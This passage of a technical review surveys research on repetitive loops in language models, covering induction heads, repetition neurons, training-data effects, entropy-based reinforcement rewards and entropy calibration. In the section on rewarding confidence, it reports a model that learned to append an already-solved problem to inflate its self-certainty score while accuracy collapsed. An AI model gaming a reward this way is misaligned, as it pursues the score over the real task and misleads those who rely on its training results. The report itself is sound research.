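Another result looks more like steering. When top-p sampling with p below 0.5 replaces greedy decoding, Pythia-1.4B still loops in almost every case, but after ordinary prompts it often repeats different words. Steering could explain why the model still loops when the words change, but so could a general tendency to copy. A p this low also leaves so few tokens to choose from that sampling disturbs the generation only slightly.

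The two kinds of repetition partly overlap. The differences between them shrink as a loop continues, and the much smaller Pythia-70M relies on the same two attention heads for both. Evidence from larger models is limited. Pythia-6.9B shows hints of the same contrast, but only in a test run at reduced numerical precision.

In an informal experiment, disabling the six strongest induction heads in GPT-2 Small increased local repetition, while disabling other heads made little difference. Given "The capital of India is", the intact model's top prediction was "home", and the damaged model's was "India". Induction heads can sustain a loop by copying, but they also bring in information from earlier in the text, and without that information a model may repeat a word that has just appeared.

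### Neurons and features that respond to repetition

Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part made of simple units called neurons. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that become more active when a loop begins. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four base models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. For every neuron, they compared the average activity over the 30 tokens before the first repeat with the average over the next 30.

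Only a small fraction of neurons showed a large increase in activation. In Google's Gemma-2B, the four with the largest increase became steadily more active as the loop continued. In all four models, these repetition neurons were most common in the last layer, with a second cluster in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect repetition and the last-layer neurons produce it.

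Hiraoka and Inui then set the neurons' activity to zero from the point where a loop would begin. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25 percent, or 35 percent at the best settings, a larger reduction than from switching off randomly chosen neurons. They conclude that these neurons account for roughly 30 percent of the looping and do not explain the rest. The true share could be higher, because other parts of the network may take over when some neurons are switched off.

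Forcing the neurons to be more active caused loops in texts that had none. Forcing on randomly chosen neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so repetition is apparently a common result of any disturbance to a network.

In one example, Hiraoka and Inui increased the activity of repetition neurons in Gemma-2B while it was writing about kitchen sink drains. The model finished its sentence, then copied sentences it had written before the intervention. They take this as a sign that the neurons promote copying earlier text rather than producing any text that is easy to repeat. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) later found, in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, that the neurons' effect on learning from examples in the context depends on how deep in the network they are.

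A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so other researchers work with features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, finds these features by learning to rebuild each state of the model as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) amplified one feature at a time in three models. They classed a feature as a repetition feature if the output then scored at least 0.4 on a measure of repeated words.

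The table gives each model's average scores on questions that ask for lists, for the layer where amplifying had the largest effect. Ordinary text reuses words, so it too scores above zero.

| Model | Unchanged | Ordinary features amplified | Repetition features amplified | Repetition features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
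| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

Yao and colleagues chose features that caused repetition when amplified, so the large increases are partly a result of that selection. The suppression results are more informative because the selection did not guarantee them. Suppression made little difference on questions that produced less repetition to begin with.

The features that recurred across different sets of questions were mostly about names, times and mathematics, which casts some doubt on whether they represent repetition itself. If a researcher strongly amplifies a feature associated with names, a model may keep producing names because they have become the most probable tokens at every step.

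### Whether anyone has looked for future predictability

Together, these experiments give a plausible explanation of loops that doesn't involve future entropy. Induction heads and other components raise the score of whatever followed the same words last time. Decoding then adds another copy, which strengthens the signal. Switching off some of these components makes loops less common. The explanation is incomplete, especially for how loops start, but the missing parts don't obviously require the model to steer toward predictable text.

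These researchers looked for components that copy text or whose activity changes with repetition. None of them looked for a representation of future entropy, and nobody appears to have published a search for one in connection with loops. The fact that they didn't report one is therefore very weak evidence that none exists.

Hiraoka and Inui's test for repetition neurons may not show what those neurons track. As a loop continues, the number of copies grows, the next token becomes more certain and the rest of the text becomes easier to predict. A neuron that tracked any of these would become more active and could pass the test.

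Researchers could test whether a neuron detects repetition or represents future entropy by using predictable text that does not repeat, such as a count from one to a hundred. Only a neuron that represents future entropy should activate on this text. It would also have to activate before a hard-to-predict token that leads into predictable text, because otherwise it might only be tracking certainty about the next token.

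Finding a neuron that estimates future entropy would not show that the model steers toward predictable text, since the estimate might just help it predict human text. The researcher would also have to change the estimate without changing the context. If the model steers, lowering the estimate for a continuation below its true entropy should raise the probability of the token that leads to it, even when human writers would rarely choose that token.

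## Experiments that change the training data or the training objective

Researchers can investigate why models respond to repetition as they do by training them differently and checking whether the loops change. Some have changed the training text, and others have changed the loss. A few have rewarded models for being predictable, which shows the effect of selecting for predictable output.

### Repetition in the training text

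Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, measured repetition as the share of pairs of neighboring words that have already occurred in the same text. "The dog saw the dog" contains four pairs and one is a repeat, so it scores 25 percent. They sorted five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, court documents and scientific papers, by this score, then cut each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words and trained a GPT-2 model on each part.

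Within every collection, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text under greedy decoding. They also amplified the repetition more than tenfold. But sorting text by repetition also sorts it by content, since lists and boilerplate end up together, so the correlation alone doesn't show that repetition is the cause.

The same pattern appeared when Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. Before fine-tuning, 48 percent of the word pairs in the text it generated with greedy decoding were repeats. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses with a repetition score of 5.5 percent, lowered this share to 15 percent. Fine-tuning instead on a similar set built from Wikipedia articles, with a score of 10.3 percent, raised it to 54 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that some assistants rarely loop partly because their instruction-tuning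 data contain little repetition. However, the two sets also differ in subject and style.

Their next experiment tests the cause more directly with repetition dropout. The training program finds word sequences that occur more than once in a passage and hides all occurrences of each one from the attention heads with a probability of 60 percent. The network must still predict the repeated words, but often without access to the earlier copy. A control condition hides the same number of random tokens. Nothing is hidden during generation.

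| Text | Wikipedia articles | Court documents | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy text, ordinary training | 47.1% | 51.7% | 74.0% |
| Greedy text, random tokens hidden | 38.3% | 38.8% | 63.4% |
| Greedy text, repeated words hidden | 9.8% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| Human text | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The models in each column had the same training text and loss. Repetition dropout mainly changed how much a network could gain by copying, and repetition fell by about four fifths on Wikipedia articles. This fits the evidence that attention heads which copy earlier text sustain loops.

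Copying does help the model predict real text, though. Repetition dropout raised perplexity on real Wikipedia text from 22.0 to 28.3. Li and colleagues also examined 300 repeated word pairs in human text. About half were grammatical, a quarter belonged to the theme of the text, and a quarter were stock expressions such as "pair of". Only the thematic words became noticeably harder for the model to predict when the earlier occurrence was hidden.

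### Whether one cause explains the others

Li and colleagues claim that earlier remedies for loops worked mainly because they penalized repetition in the training data. Fu and colleagues, for example, had proposed merging high-inflow word pairs. Merging all such pairs affected 31 percent of the training words and reduced repetition from 47.1 to 41.9 percent. Merging only the pairs that also repeat affected 8 percent of the words and worked almost as well, at 43.6 percent. Merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs increased repetition to 52.4 percent. These results support the claim, although no version came close to the human figure.

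The evidence from another remedy, ScaleGrad, is weaker. ScaleGrad changes the training updates to penalize words that have already appeared, and it reduced repetition to 12.5 percent. Restricting the penalty to words that repeat in the training text reduced repetition to 17.5 percent. Penalizing an equal number of random earlier words reduced it to 23.0 percent, achieving about four fifths of the targeted penalty's reduction. Some of the random words may have been repeats, but much of ScaleGrad's effect apparently doesn't depend on penalizing repeats specifically.

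ScaleGrad is a descendant of unlikelihood training, which Sean Welleck and co-workers introduced in 2019. They blamed the objective of likelihood training, because it concentrates on the next token and neglects the sequence as a whole. Their token-level method adds a penalty of

−log(1 − p(c))

for each word c that has already appeared and is not the correct next word. If the model gives such a word a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. At 0.01, it is only 0.01.

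In Li and colleagues' comparison, token-level unlikelihood training reduced repetition from 47.1 to 36.8 percent and left perplexity almost unchanged. Repetition dropout also reduced repetition while keeping the likelihood objective, which suggests that this objective does not produce severe repetition by itself and that much depends on what the network can learn to copy.

### What a model learns first

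Repetition is also prominent in the early stages of training. Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, trained GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 Wikipedia passages for 100 epochs. At intervals, they gave the model real text and recorded whether its most probable next token had already appeared in the text.

Early in training, the model's top choice was a repeat at about 90 percent of positions. The model learned to predict new words more slowly than repeated ones. Its loss on unseen text was lowest after about 1,500 steps, when its top choices were still repeats much more often than the real next words were. Developers often stop training at that point to prevent overfitting, which is learning the training examples too closely to predict other text well. When Guan and Huang continued training, the share of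 repeated tokens in text generated by greedy decoding approached the human level, but the text no longer fitted the prompt.

Guan and Huang conclude that models learn simple repetitive patterns first and overestimate the probability of repetition. Word frequency may explain part of the early result. After a few hundred words, "the" and "of" have almost certainly appeared, so a model that has learned only which words are common will seem to be copying.

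A model's top choice is also a poor measure of the total probability it gives to repeated words. A model can assign 90% of its probability to new words and still have a repeated word such as "the" as its top choice. The measurements therefore show why greedy decoding repeats itself, but not how much the model overestimates repetition.

Guan and Huang counter the early preference for repetition by saving an early version of the model and, during further training, adding its scores to those of the final model wherever the early version wrongly predicts a repeat. The final model has to learn scores that compensate for this mistake, and it then generates text without the early version. Under greedy decoding, the share of tokens that had appeared among the previous 16 fell from 41 to 23 percent, compared with 17 percent in human text. The share that had appeared among the previous 128 remained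 well above the human level, and Guan and Huang acknowledge that the model can still loop.

They suspect that loops persist because the model learns little about distant text except how to copy it. As they lengthened the context, predictions of repeated tokens improved up to about 160 tokens of context, but predictions of new tokens stopped improving at about 50. To test the idea, they trained new models on three versions of the Wikipedia data and counted how often greedy decoding looped.

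| Training text | Generated texts that loop |
|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 60% |
| Unrelated sentences | 96% |
| Unrelated sentences that share almost no words with nearby ones | 2% |

In the second version, distant sentences are connected only by the common words they share. The third version removes most of that connection too. The loss was the same each time, so changing the training text alone took the models from almost never looping to almost always looping.

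This is strong evidence about the source of loops but weaker evidence against steering. A loop makes text predictable only to a model that assigns high probability to the repetition continuing. The third model had little opportunity to learn to do this, so it might not loop even if it favored predictable text. A researcher would also need to check whether it moved to another kind of predictable text, which counting loops can't show.

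### Confident models that rarely loop

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* that making models more confident made them less repetitive, which suggests that low entropy alone does not cause loops. They took pretrained models and trained them for 20 passes over the same 2,000 excerpts from fiction, each 256 tokens long. By the end, the loss on these excerpts was almost zero. They call this process hyperfitting.

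They then gave each model the first 32 tokens of 300 texts from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News, and used greedy decoding to continue them. Human judges compared each continuation with the original. The table shows how often the judges preferred the model's text or rated the two equally good. It also shows the share of distinct tokens among the last 96, which is 74 percent in the original texts.

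| Model | Judged at least as good, before | After | Different tokens, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9% | 34.3% | 17.0% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1% | 45.2% | 32.2% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% | 42.9% | 34.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | 52.4% | 50.6% | 61.6% |

The smallest hyperfitted model did about as well as an ordinary model more than 60 times its size. Models also did better with greedy decoding after hyperfitting than with top-p sampling before it. Before hyperfitting, text sampled from Llama 3.1 8B matched or beat the original text in 38.5 percent of comparisons.

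The models did not achieve this by copying the fiction. Fewer than 2 percent of the generated texts contained more than ten consecutive tokens from it, and the ratings hardly changed when a program blocked such passages. The continuations also did not all resemble one another. Their average overlap changed little, and the most similar ones became much less alike.

Yet the models had become much more confident. On the human-written texts, the average entropy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 3.47 to 1.46, and the probability of its top choice rose from 48 to 74 percent. Much of this confidence was misplaced, since perplexity on the same texts rose from 13 to 103. In one example, a hyperfitted model gave "Manchester" a probability of almost zero, but once "Manchester" was in the text, it gave "United" 93 percent, although neither word occurred in the fiction.

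A model can therefore have low next-token entropy without repeating itself. Lowering the temperature would also have made the models more confident, but it would not have changed the ranking of the tokens or the greedy text, so hyperfitting must have changed which token ranks first. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that training to a very low loss teaches a model to rank an acceptable token first.

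This fits the mechanism that Pipis and colleagues proposed for reasoning models. In their example, a weak learner divides the probability of the correct step among several candidates, so an easy step becomes the most likely. A learner with almost zero loss cannot do that on its training text because it gives each correct token nearly all the probability. It isn't clear why the improvement carries over to new text. The order of the training examples also matters, since shuffling the same excerpts changed about 30 percent of the top choices.

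The type of training text also made a large difference. Llama 3.1 8B reached an average rating of 66 percent after hyperfitting on BBC News, compared with 51 percent for Wikipedia and 41 percent for fiction. The model trained on news did best even on fiction and Wikipedia texts.

Carlsson and colleagues obtained a similar result with the picture model Image GPT. Under greedy decoding, it completed pictures with repetitive patterns, and hyperfitting it on 2,000 images improved the completions. The repetition is also evidence against an objection from a critic of the Bayesian account of loops, who had seen no such problem in hundreds of Image GPT's pictures. The two observations may well differ because of the decoding method.

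They take the picture result as strong evidence that loops do not come from repetition in natural language. That contradicts Li and colleagues if their explanation is about language alone. But pictures also contain repetition, such as in skies and walls, so the result does not rule out a broader explanation in which models learn to copy from any repetitive data.

Hyperfitting shows that a model's confidence doesn't imply a tendency to loop. It doesn't settle whether ordinary models steer toward predictable text, because that hypothesis concerns the choice between more and less predictable continuations. If a model is confident about almost every continuation, looping adds little predictability.

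### Rewarding a model for its own predictability

Hyperfitting makes models confident through training on fixed text, whereas reinforcement learning can reward confidence in text that a model writes itself. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, did this without using any correct answers. For a response of T tokens, the reward was

R = (1/T) × Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v),

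where pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t. The inner sum is the negative of the entropy at that position, so R is highest when the model is nearly certain throughout. The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

This training often made the model better at reasoning, even though one might expect it to teach the model to loop, since an early token can earn reward by leading to text that the model finds easy to predict. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and for a comparison model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

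| Test | Before training | Format reward | Low-entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

Except on GSM8K, training used the test questions without their answers. On GSM8K, this model gained nothing beyond the effect of formatting, but a Mistral model improved from 39 percent with the format reward to 49 percent, so the benefit can extend to new questions.

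The method works when confident responses are more often correct. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that accuracy was most closely related to confidence near the end of a response. They warn that training could fail catastrophically if a model is confidently wrong.

Averaging entropy over the tokens can also reward the model for adding a loop. Suppose a 500-token response has an average entropy of 0.5 nats, so its reward is −0.5. If the model then adds 2,500 looping tokens with an entropy of 0.01 nats each, the average falls to about 0.09 nats and the reward rises to about −0.09, even though the total entropy has risen from 250 to 275 nats.

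Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, tested this danger by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with a reward for low average entropy. (The formula in their appendix has the opposite sign, but their description and results show that lower entropy earned more reward.) The base model already produced many repetitive responses, and after a few updates it wrote the same character over and over, whatever the prompt.

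They also tried other rewards and the larger Qwen2.5-3B.

| Reward | Model | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Low average entropy | 1.5B | Collapse into one repeated character |
| Low average entropy | 3B | Early gains, then a steady decline and longer responses |
| Log probability of the whole response | 3B | Length and accuracy fall sharply |
| Log probability per token | 1.5B | Responses grow too long and training becomes unstable |
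| Random | 3B | Severe decline |
| Self-certainty | 1.5B and 3B | Accuracy improves without collapse |

Rewarding the log probability of the whole response comes closest to the steering formula. When a model samples its own text, the average surprisal of a response equals its expected total entropy, so the average reward is the negative of the future entropy measured from the start of the response. Training on this reward shortened responses, because each further token can only lower the log probability. Responses grew longer with a per-token reward, which removes this incentive to stop.

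A preference for predictable text can lead to early endings if it applies to total entropy, or to endless text if it applies to average entropy. The steering formula uses the total, so it fits endless loops less well than a preference for low average entropy does.

The last row of the table, where the reward is self-certainty, shows that rewarding confidence need not cause collapse. Self-certainty measures how far a next-token distribution is from uniform over the vocabulary. Unlike entropy, which cannot fall below zero, self-certainty keeps rising as the probabilities of unlikely tokens shrink. With this reward, the 1.5B model produced less gibberish, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.2 to 71 percent.

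When a fixed copy of the original model calculated self-certainty, the model being trained learned after about 100 updates to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. Accuracy collapsed and responses became much longer. This behavior fits steering better than a loop does, since the model had found easy text that was not simply a repeated phrase. The model did not learn this trick when the scoring model changed along with it during training.

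The collapse of the 1.5B model is good evidence that selection for low entropy can produce endless repetition, but how often this would happen is less clear. Prabhudesai and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which presumably already repeated themselves less. Zhao and colleagues' standard learning rate was also 30 times as high, which makes sudden changes more likely. The decline under random rewards shows that their setup could damage a model even when the reward didn't favor predictable text. However, self-certainty succeeded with the same 1.5B model, which suggests that the entropy reward mattered too.

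The starting model also matters because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model already produces at least occasionally. Qwen2.5-1.5B repeated itself before anyone rewarded it for low entropy, and the reward made this behavior dominant. Even before training, the 7B model sometimes solved a problem and then moved on to an unrelated one, and early training with self-certainty made this more common.

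### Entropy loss without a reward for it

Entropy can also fall when training rewards only correct answers and not predictability itself. Suppose a model gives ten possible answers a probability of 0.1 each, and one of them is correct. The entropy is 3.32 bits. If training raises the correct answer to 0.9 and the other nine split the rest evenly, the entropy drops to about 0.79 bits. The model has become more predictable because training shifted probability to the correct answer.

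Entropy can drop too far if the model settles on one approach before it has explored better ones. Verma's (2026) book, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, deals with rewards that a program can check, such as an exact match with the correct answer. It describes an AI search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 of training. Later attempts to fix the agent ran into the opposite problem, an "entropy explosion". These are one practitioner's training runs rather than a controlled comparison, but they illustrate that developers can end up with a low-entropy model unintentionally.

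Such a model need not loop, as hyperfitting shows, and a loop would not show which reward the model had received. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists a model's own certainty among the current sources of reward for reasoning models, and warns that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. An assistant with an unknown training history could therefore plausibly have been rewarded for confidence, but its developers' records would be better evidence of this than its loops.

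### Habit or goal

Selecting for predictable output can produce loops. But GPT-2 also looped in 60 percent of Guan and Huang's tests after ordinary training on Wikipedia passages, with no reward for predictability. A loop is therefore only weak evidence that a model was selected for predictable output.

Even a model trained with such a reward may not have predictability as a goal. Training could simply have strengthened a habit of repeating one character because that habit earned a high reward. A model that did pursue low entropy might behave the same way as long as repetition remained the easiest way to achieve it.

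Inserting random words after every repetition could distinguish the two explanations here as well. The researcher would need a checkpoint saved before the collapse was complete, while the model still produced varied text, and a context with enough examples for the model to learn that random words follow repetition. The researcher would first check that the model's next-token distribution spreads out after a repetition, which would show that it has learned the rule. If the model then switched to other predictable text, such as counting, more often than when the random words came at unrelated points, that would suggest it is responding to predictability itself.

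The same test would then be more informative for ordinary models. If it detected steering in a model trained with an entropy reward but not in a looping base model, that would be some evidence that the base model does not steer. If it detected steering in neither, the rewarded model might have only a habit, or the test might be too weak to detect a goal.

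## Measurements of entropy over long generated texts

Researchers have measured base models' entropy per token and their log loss on human text, and found that entropy rises as the models write. If a model steers toward predictable text, its entropy should fall, or at least stay below its log loss on human text.

The test requires sampling at temperature 1 without discarding any tokens, so that any drift toward predictable text must come from the model. Other decoding methods can cause the drift themselves.

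Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023) measured the size of that effect in *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding*. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first 256 tokens of Wikipedia paragraphs and tracked its entropy over the next 128, averaging over neighboring tokens. On human text, the average stayed nearly flat at a little under 3 nats, and about 87 percent of the values lay in a band roughly 2 nats wide. The average was outside this band about 45 percent of the time with greedy decoding and nearly 60 percent with beam search, mostly below it in both cases. When sampling from the 30 most probable tokens, it was outside the band 15 percent of the time, about as often as on human text. Across decoding methods, falling below the band correlated with repetition at 0.96, though this doesn't show which causes the other.

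Arora and colleagues then tried two ways of keeping greedy decoding inside the band. When entropy rose above the band, the program sampled a token instead of taking the most probable one. When entropy stayed below the band for several tokens in a row, the program went back to where entropy had begun to fall and took the next most probable token there.

| Method | Repetition score |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 2.54 |
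| Going back when entropy is low | 2.12 |
| Sampling when entropy is high | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.70 |
| Human text | 0.61 |

Going back achieved little by itself, even though the program did it about nine times per text. The output kept returning to low entropy by different routes. Greedy decoding, which the program was still using, is enough to explain this, although a model that steers toward low entropy would also be expected to produce it. Sampling at the uncertain points removed most of the repetition, which suggests that many loops begin where greedy decoding chooses among several plausible tokens. This fits the mechanism that Pipis and colleagues proposed for reasoning models.

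### Entropy calibration

A model is entropy calibrated if its entropy on its own text equals its log loss on human text:

E[−log p̂(ŷ)] = E[−log p̂(y)].

Here p̂ is the model's probability for a whole text, ŷ is a text sampled from the model, y is a text written by a person, and E is the average over many texts. The two sides differ only in whose text the model is scoring. The entropy calibration error is the left side minus the right. A positive error means the model is less certain about its own text than about human text, and a negative error means it is more certain.

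Comparing the entropy of generated text with log loss on human text is more informative than tracking entropy alone. A longer context often helps a model predict, so entropy could fall slightly over a text without any steering toward predictable text. Log loss on human text would then fall for the same reason, and the difference between the two would stay at zero.

A calibrated model can still be a bad one. If a model's predictions reflect only how common each word is, it will write nonsense, but its entropy will match its log loss.

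### Rising entropy in base models

The first measurements are in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* by Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019). They tested two LSTMs, an older type of network, and two transformers. They had each model continue real text and estimated the model's entropy at the 700th word from more than 500 samples. The table gives the results as perplexities.

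| Model | Perplexity on real text | Perplexity on its own text |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, small news corpus | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM, large news corpus | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, large news corpus | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | 23.7 | 61.2 |

All four models' predictions became less certain as the generated text grew longer. GPT-2's entropy was about 0.95 nats per word higher than its log loss. This comparison is a little rough because OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training or validation text, so Braverman and colleagues used several *New York Times* articles instead.

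They also proved that a very accurate model can still be badly miscalibrated. Let ε be the average amount per token by which the model's log loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. Over a text of T tokens, the excess adds up to εT. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits how much any bounded quantity can differ, on average, between human text and the model's text. For surprisal per token, with a vocabulary of M tokens, the limit is roughly

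√(2εT) × log M.

If ε is 0.001 nats and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the bound is about 1.5 nats for a text of 10 tokens and about 15 nats for a text of 1,000. The highest entropy possible with that vocabulary is 10.8 nats, so the bound excludes no possible value at 1,000 tokens.

Braverman and colleagues give an example that reaches this worst case, in which a model predicts human text perfectly except that at every token it has a 1 in T chance of switching permanently to random words. For T = 1,000, this flaw raises the model's loss on human text by only about 0.001 nats per token. But when the model generates 1,000 tokens, about 37 percent of them are random on average. If human text has an entropy of 3 nats per token, the model's text averages about 5.9.

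The bound allows entropy to drift down as well as up. If the same model switched to an endless loop instead of random words, its log loss on human text would be no worse, but the entropy of its own text would drop to about 1.9 nats. Small errors could therefore have made language models drift toward predictable text. In the measurements, the models drifted toward less predictable text, which counts against strong steering.

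### Whether larger models drift less

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 19 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia), ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems, each given a 128-token prompt from the human version. Each model generated up to 1,024 tokens for each of 5,000 examples per dataset.

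The models' log loss on the human versions stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a text. Their entropy on their own text started close to that log loss and then rose above it. On Wikipedia articles and stories, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, but on code it rose more slowly in the larger models.

Cao and colleagues fitted a power law relating calibration error to model size, with an exponent of around −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. A model ten times as large would therefore have about 11 percent less error on prose and about 50 percent less on code.

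This is useful evidence about steering, because if the ability to steer grew with the ability to predict, the largest models should come closest to having entropy below their log loss. They do move in that direction on code, but only toward calibration, as expected of models that make fewer mistakes, and they hardly move on prose.

### Rare tokens that derail a text

Cao and colleagues attribute the rise in entropy to rare tokens, which Holtzman and colleagues had already blamed for gibberish. When sampling picks a token that rarely appeared in the training data, the model has learned little about what follows it, so it spreads probability over more possible next tokens.

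They work this out for a toy model that learns only from counts. The training data consist of m tokens, and the ith most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. The model writes normally until it emits a token that it saw only once in training, and from then on its entropy is higher by a fixed amount C. If the chance of emitting such a token is q per step, entropy after t steps is higher by about q × t × C, as long as q × t is small. If q is 0.0001 and C is 4 nats, entropy is about 0.4 nats higher after 1,000 tokens.

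More training data reduces q, but sometimes only slowly, because a larger dataset also contains new rare tokens. In the toy model, q is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). Ten times as much data cuts q by more than half if α is 1.5, but by only about a fifth if α is 1.1. If developers scale the data along with the model, calibration error should scale with the same exponent as q.

| Text | α, measured from word frequencies | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
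|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The theory correctly predicts that error shrinks faster on code than on prose. But this is weak evidence because it comes from only three datasets, two of which behave alike, and Cao and colleagues call for testing on more. They also infer the role of rare tokens from the exponents, without identifying the tokens that caused individual texts to go wrong. The newer model families improve faster than the older ones, which the researchers suspect is due to a late stage of training on cleaner, less varied data.

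If the account is right, it counts against the steering hypothesis. A token that derails the text leads to very high future entropy, so a model that steered toward predictable text would avoid such tokens more than human writers do, but base models produce too many of them.

### Lower entropy after instruction tuning

Cao and colleagues ran the same comparison on the instruction-tuned versions of these models, except for Pythia, which has none. Instruction tuning generally lowered entropy and raised log loss on human text. In the largest models it lowered entropy too far, leaving it below the log loss. But the effect of size was not consistent across families, and in Llama 3 instruction tuning seemed to increase the calibration error. The researchers suspect a fault in how their software split text into tokens for Llama 3.

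This doesn't establish that instruction-tuned models steer toward predictable text, because lowering the temperature has the same two effects without any looking ahead. When Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature of the base models in steps from 1 to 0.8, entropy also fell and log loss also rose. Instruction tuning may simply sharpen each next-token distribution in a similar way. Any training that rewarded low entropy would also reduce entropy.

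The comparison with human text is also less informative for these models, because their probabilities no longer simply estimate how human text continues. A model that answers in one style will have low entropy and will predict human text in other styles poorly, whether or not it favors text that is easy to continue.

### A correction that looks like steering

Lowering the temperature calibrates a base model but makes it worse at predicting human text. Cao and colleagues asked whether that cost is unavoidable. Their answer is a correction that replaces the model's probability for each token with one proportional to

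p̂(token)^(1 + α) × exp(−α × H(token)).

H is the future entropy after the token, and α is a weight, unrelated to the α for word frequencies. When the weight is positive, the correction penalizes tokens that make the rest of the text hard to predict, much as the steering formula does. But this procedure fits the weight to human text by choosing the value with the lowest log loss.

Suppose people write an odd token 1 percent of the time at some point in a text. The model gives it a 5 percent probability, and choosing it adds 30 nats of future entropy compared with the only alternative.

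| Weight | Corrected probability of the odd token | Log loss at this position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.081 nats |
| 0.05 | 1% | 0.056 nats |
| 0.10 | 0.2% | 0.064 nats |

A weight of 0.05 makes the model's predictions accurate when judged against human writing, although it looks like steering when the corrected model is compared with the original. Above that value, the correction does become steering, because the odd token becomes rarer than it is in human text and the log loss starts to rise again.

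The uncorrected model errs in the opposite direction. Its β in the steering formula is about −0.055, as if it were steering toward unpredictable text. The obvious explanation is that it overestimates the probability of a rare token, not that it prefers unpredictable text. A small positive β would likewise be weak evidence of a preference for predictable text.

The full procedure works backward from the end of the text. At the last position there is no future entropy, so it only fits the weight. It then trains a predictor of the entropy that remains after each possible earlier token, fits the weight for the position before, and continues to the beginning. Cao and colleagues prove two things about the result:

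- The corrected model's log loss on human text is no higher than the original's. A weight of zero leaves the model unchanged, so the best weight cannot do worse.
- Over T tokens, its entropy differs from its log loss by at most 2Tδ + Σ(1 + αₜ)ε, where δ is the average error of the entropy predictors and ε measures how far each weight is from the exact optimum.

The second result holds because, at the best weight, the surprisal of the next token plus the future entropy after it has the same average whether a person or the corrected model picks the token. Replacing a human token with a model token therefore doesn't change the expected total surprisal. Doing this at every position turns the log loss on human text into the entropy of the model's own text, so the two are equal, apart from the errors δ and ε.

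The theorem assumes that someone can train accurate predictors of future entropy. Cao and colleagues did not run the procedure, which needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary. With 1,000 positions and 50,000 tokens, that would be 50 million predictors, each trained on repeated samples from the model.

### Versions that researchers have run

Braverman and colleagues had already tried a correction that needs much less computation because it uses only the entropy of the token after the candidate. They fitted one weight to real text for an LSTM, and the perplexity of its long generated texts fell by almost 20. They don't report the weight, and their formula and explanation give it opposite signs, but the fall in perplexity implies that the correction penalized high entropy.

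They also applied a correction to a transformer and found that its texts became shorter and more concise. In one example, the original model keeps adding items to a company's list of business risks, including "arrogance and complacency among financial analysts", while the corrected model stops after five. The correction penalizes future entropy, which should make the model more likely to end a text, but part of the contrast arises because they chose openings for which the original model had written unusually long texts.

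In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, Ahmed and Singh (2026) present EPIC, a decoding program that looks four tokens ahead. It multiplies each token's probability by exp(−α × H), where H is the entropy over those four tokens only. To reduce computation, EPIC estimates H only for tokens that the random draw could still select. Ahmed and Singh choose α by minimizing log loss on held-out text or on text from a larger model.

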